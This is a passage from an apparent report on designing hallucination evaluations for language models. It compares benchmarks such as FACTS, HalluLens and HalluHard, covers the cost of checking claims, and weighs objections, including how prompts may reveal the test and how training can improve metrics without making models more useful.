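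These figures assume one response per topic. Adding responses on the same topics helps less than adding topics, because it doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of topics. In an example from Miller, answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

### Cheaper versions

The easiest option is to score the extra details in models' answers to an existing question test. Haas and colleagues instruct their grader to ignore these details, so an evaluator could, without writing new prompts, pass the same responses to a second grader that checks only those details. However, this method covers only details close to the question, and it finds almost nothing if the model is prompted to give just the answer.

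Adding longer tasks to a question suite costs more but lets it cover open-ended writing. Using the same topics for both matters more than having many tasks, because otherwise a difference between formats may only reflect how difficult the topics are. To save money, *HalluHard* checks five randomly chosen claims from each response. That is enough to estimate the error rate per claim, but not how many responses are free of errors. If a response makes 20 claims and one is false, a sample of five has a 25% chance of including the false one.

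A company can also sample real conversations. Like the list on which carers rate patients' behavior, this can reveal falsehoods that no test prompt brings out. Removing names wouldn't solve the privacy problem this raises, because claims about unnamed people are usually impossible to check. The company would have to check and label the claims inside a secure system, use only conversations from users who have agreed, and release only totals for large groups. Many claims about users' own lives and documents would still be impossible to check.

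### What current suites combine

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) comes closer than most tests to covering both kinds. It has four parts:

| Part | Task | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Answer short questions from memory | The answer |
| Search | Answer harder questions with a search tool | The answer |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about an image | Whether the essential facts are there, and whether anything in the response is contradicted |
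| Grounding | Write a long response based on a supplied document | Whether every claim has support, and whether the response does what the user asked |

The Multimodal part does catch volunteered errors. For each image, people list the essential facts and some further ones, so the judge has evidence about details that a good answer could leave out. One model's description of an alphabet mural included all four essential facts but added that the artist's name was in white text. The response failed because the text was listed as black.

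The Grounding part also guards against empty answers. A response to a question about falling revenue that mentions only unspecified "challenges" contains nothing false, but the judges disqualify it for not addressing the request.

Separate scores are useful because an average can hide large differences between models. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same average across all four parts, at 52% and 50%. But o3 scored 57% on Parametric and 36% on Grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% and 70%. These differences don't show that provoked and spontaneous fabrication can vary independently, because Grounding supplies the facts, while Parametric requires the model to recall them.

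The suite still has no open-ended writing from memory and no tasks without a factual aim. Its parts cover different facts, and its judges mark a whole response as accurate or not, without recording how many claims are false or which ones the user requested. In another example, a user asks for a butterfly's genus. The model names the wrong genus and then wrongly places the butterfly in Europe and the Middle East. The judge records a single contradiction verdict, although the wrong genus is a provoked fabrication and the wrong location is a spontaneous one.

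*HalluLens* combines short questions with long answers from memory, but the two cover different topics, and it does not label what each prompt requested. *HalluHard* uses long conversations and a separate set of short questions, and found that models declined to answer the short questions much more often. It also tells models to cite sources for their factual claims, so any citations they invent are provoked.

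### Objections

**Checking claims takes a lot of time.** Two people working on *HalluHard* needed around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims, because they had to read the cited papers. At that pace, checking all of Alder's and Birch's volunteered claims would take more than 1,000 hours, while rechecking only the flagged ones would take about 110. Both should go faster if the records are already in a file. The follow-up questions can also cover a sample of claims, as long as it includes true ones for comparison.

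The labels are subjective, especially for expected claims, so the evaluator should calculate the results both without those claims and with them counted as volunteered. Suppose Alder and Birch each made 800 expected claims, and 120 of Alder's and 40 of Birch's were false. Including them would raise Alder's spontaneous rate from 9% to 9.5% and Birch's from 3% to 3.3%, small changes that leave the ranking the same. If the ranking did change, the evaluator would have to report that it depends on the labels.

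**The prompts may reveal the test.** A prompt such as "Write an accurate history, including only facts you are sure of" measures how well a model follows a warning that most users never give. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues told models to provide only the requested information, which suited their purpose but would suppress the volunteered details that matter here. Prompts adapted from real requests are less likely to reveal the test, and the evaluator can mix them with ordinary tasks. Obscure topics may still look suspicious, so the results are worth comparing with a sample of real use, if available.

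**Developers may train models to improve the metric.** Each rate can be improved without making a model more useful. A model can lower its number of falsehoods per 1,000 words by padding, its rate per claim by stating obvious truths, and its share of responses with an error by writing short texts. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent uninformative answers by rewarding responses that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This didn't raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred shorter, more accurate responses.

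Scoring relevance works better. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when a model was trained without a reward for relevance, a judge preferred its responses to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding that reward raised the figure to 54.4%, and precision still rose by 23 points. The last row of the results table therefore counts only relevant true claims.

Keeping the topics secret also helps. The *FACTS Leaderboard* keeps some of its prompts secret and has Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data competitions, run the tests. *HalluLens* generates new questions for every evaluation, and its short-question scores varied by only about one point between versions. Fresh topics prevent developers from training on the answers, but developers can still train a model to write less, so the evaluator still has to publish all the rates together.
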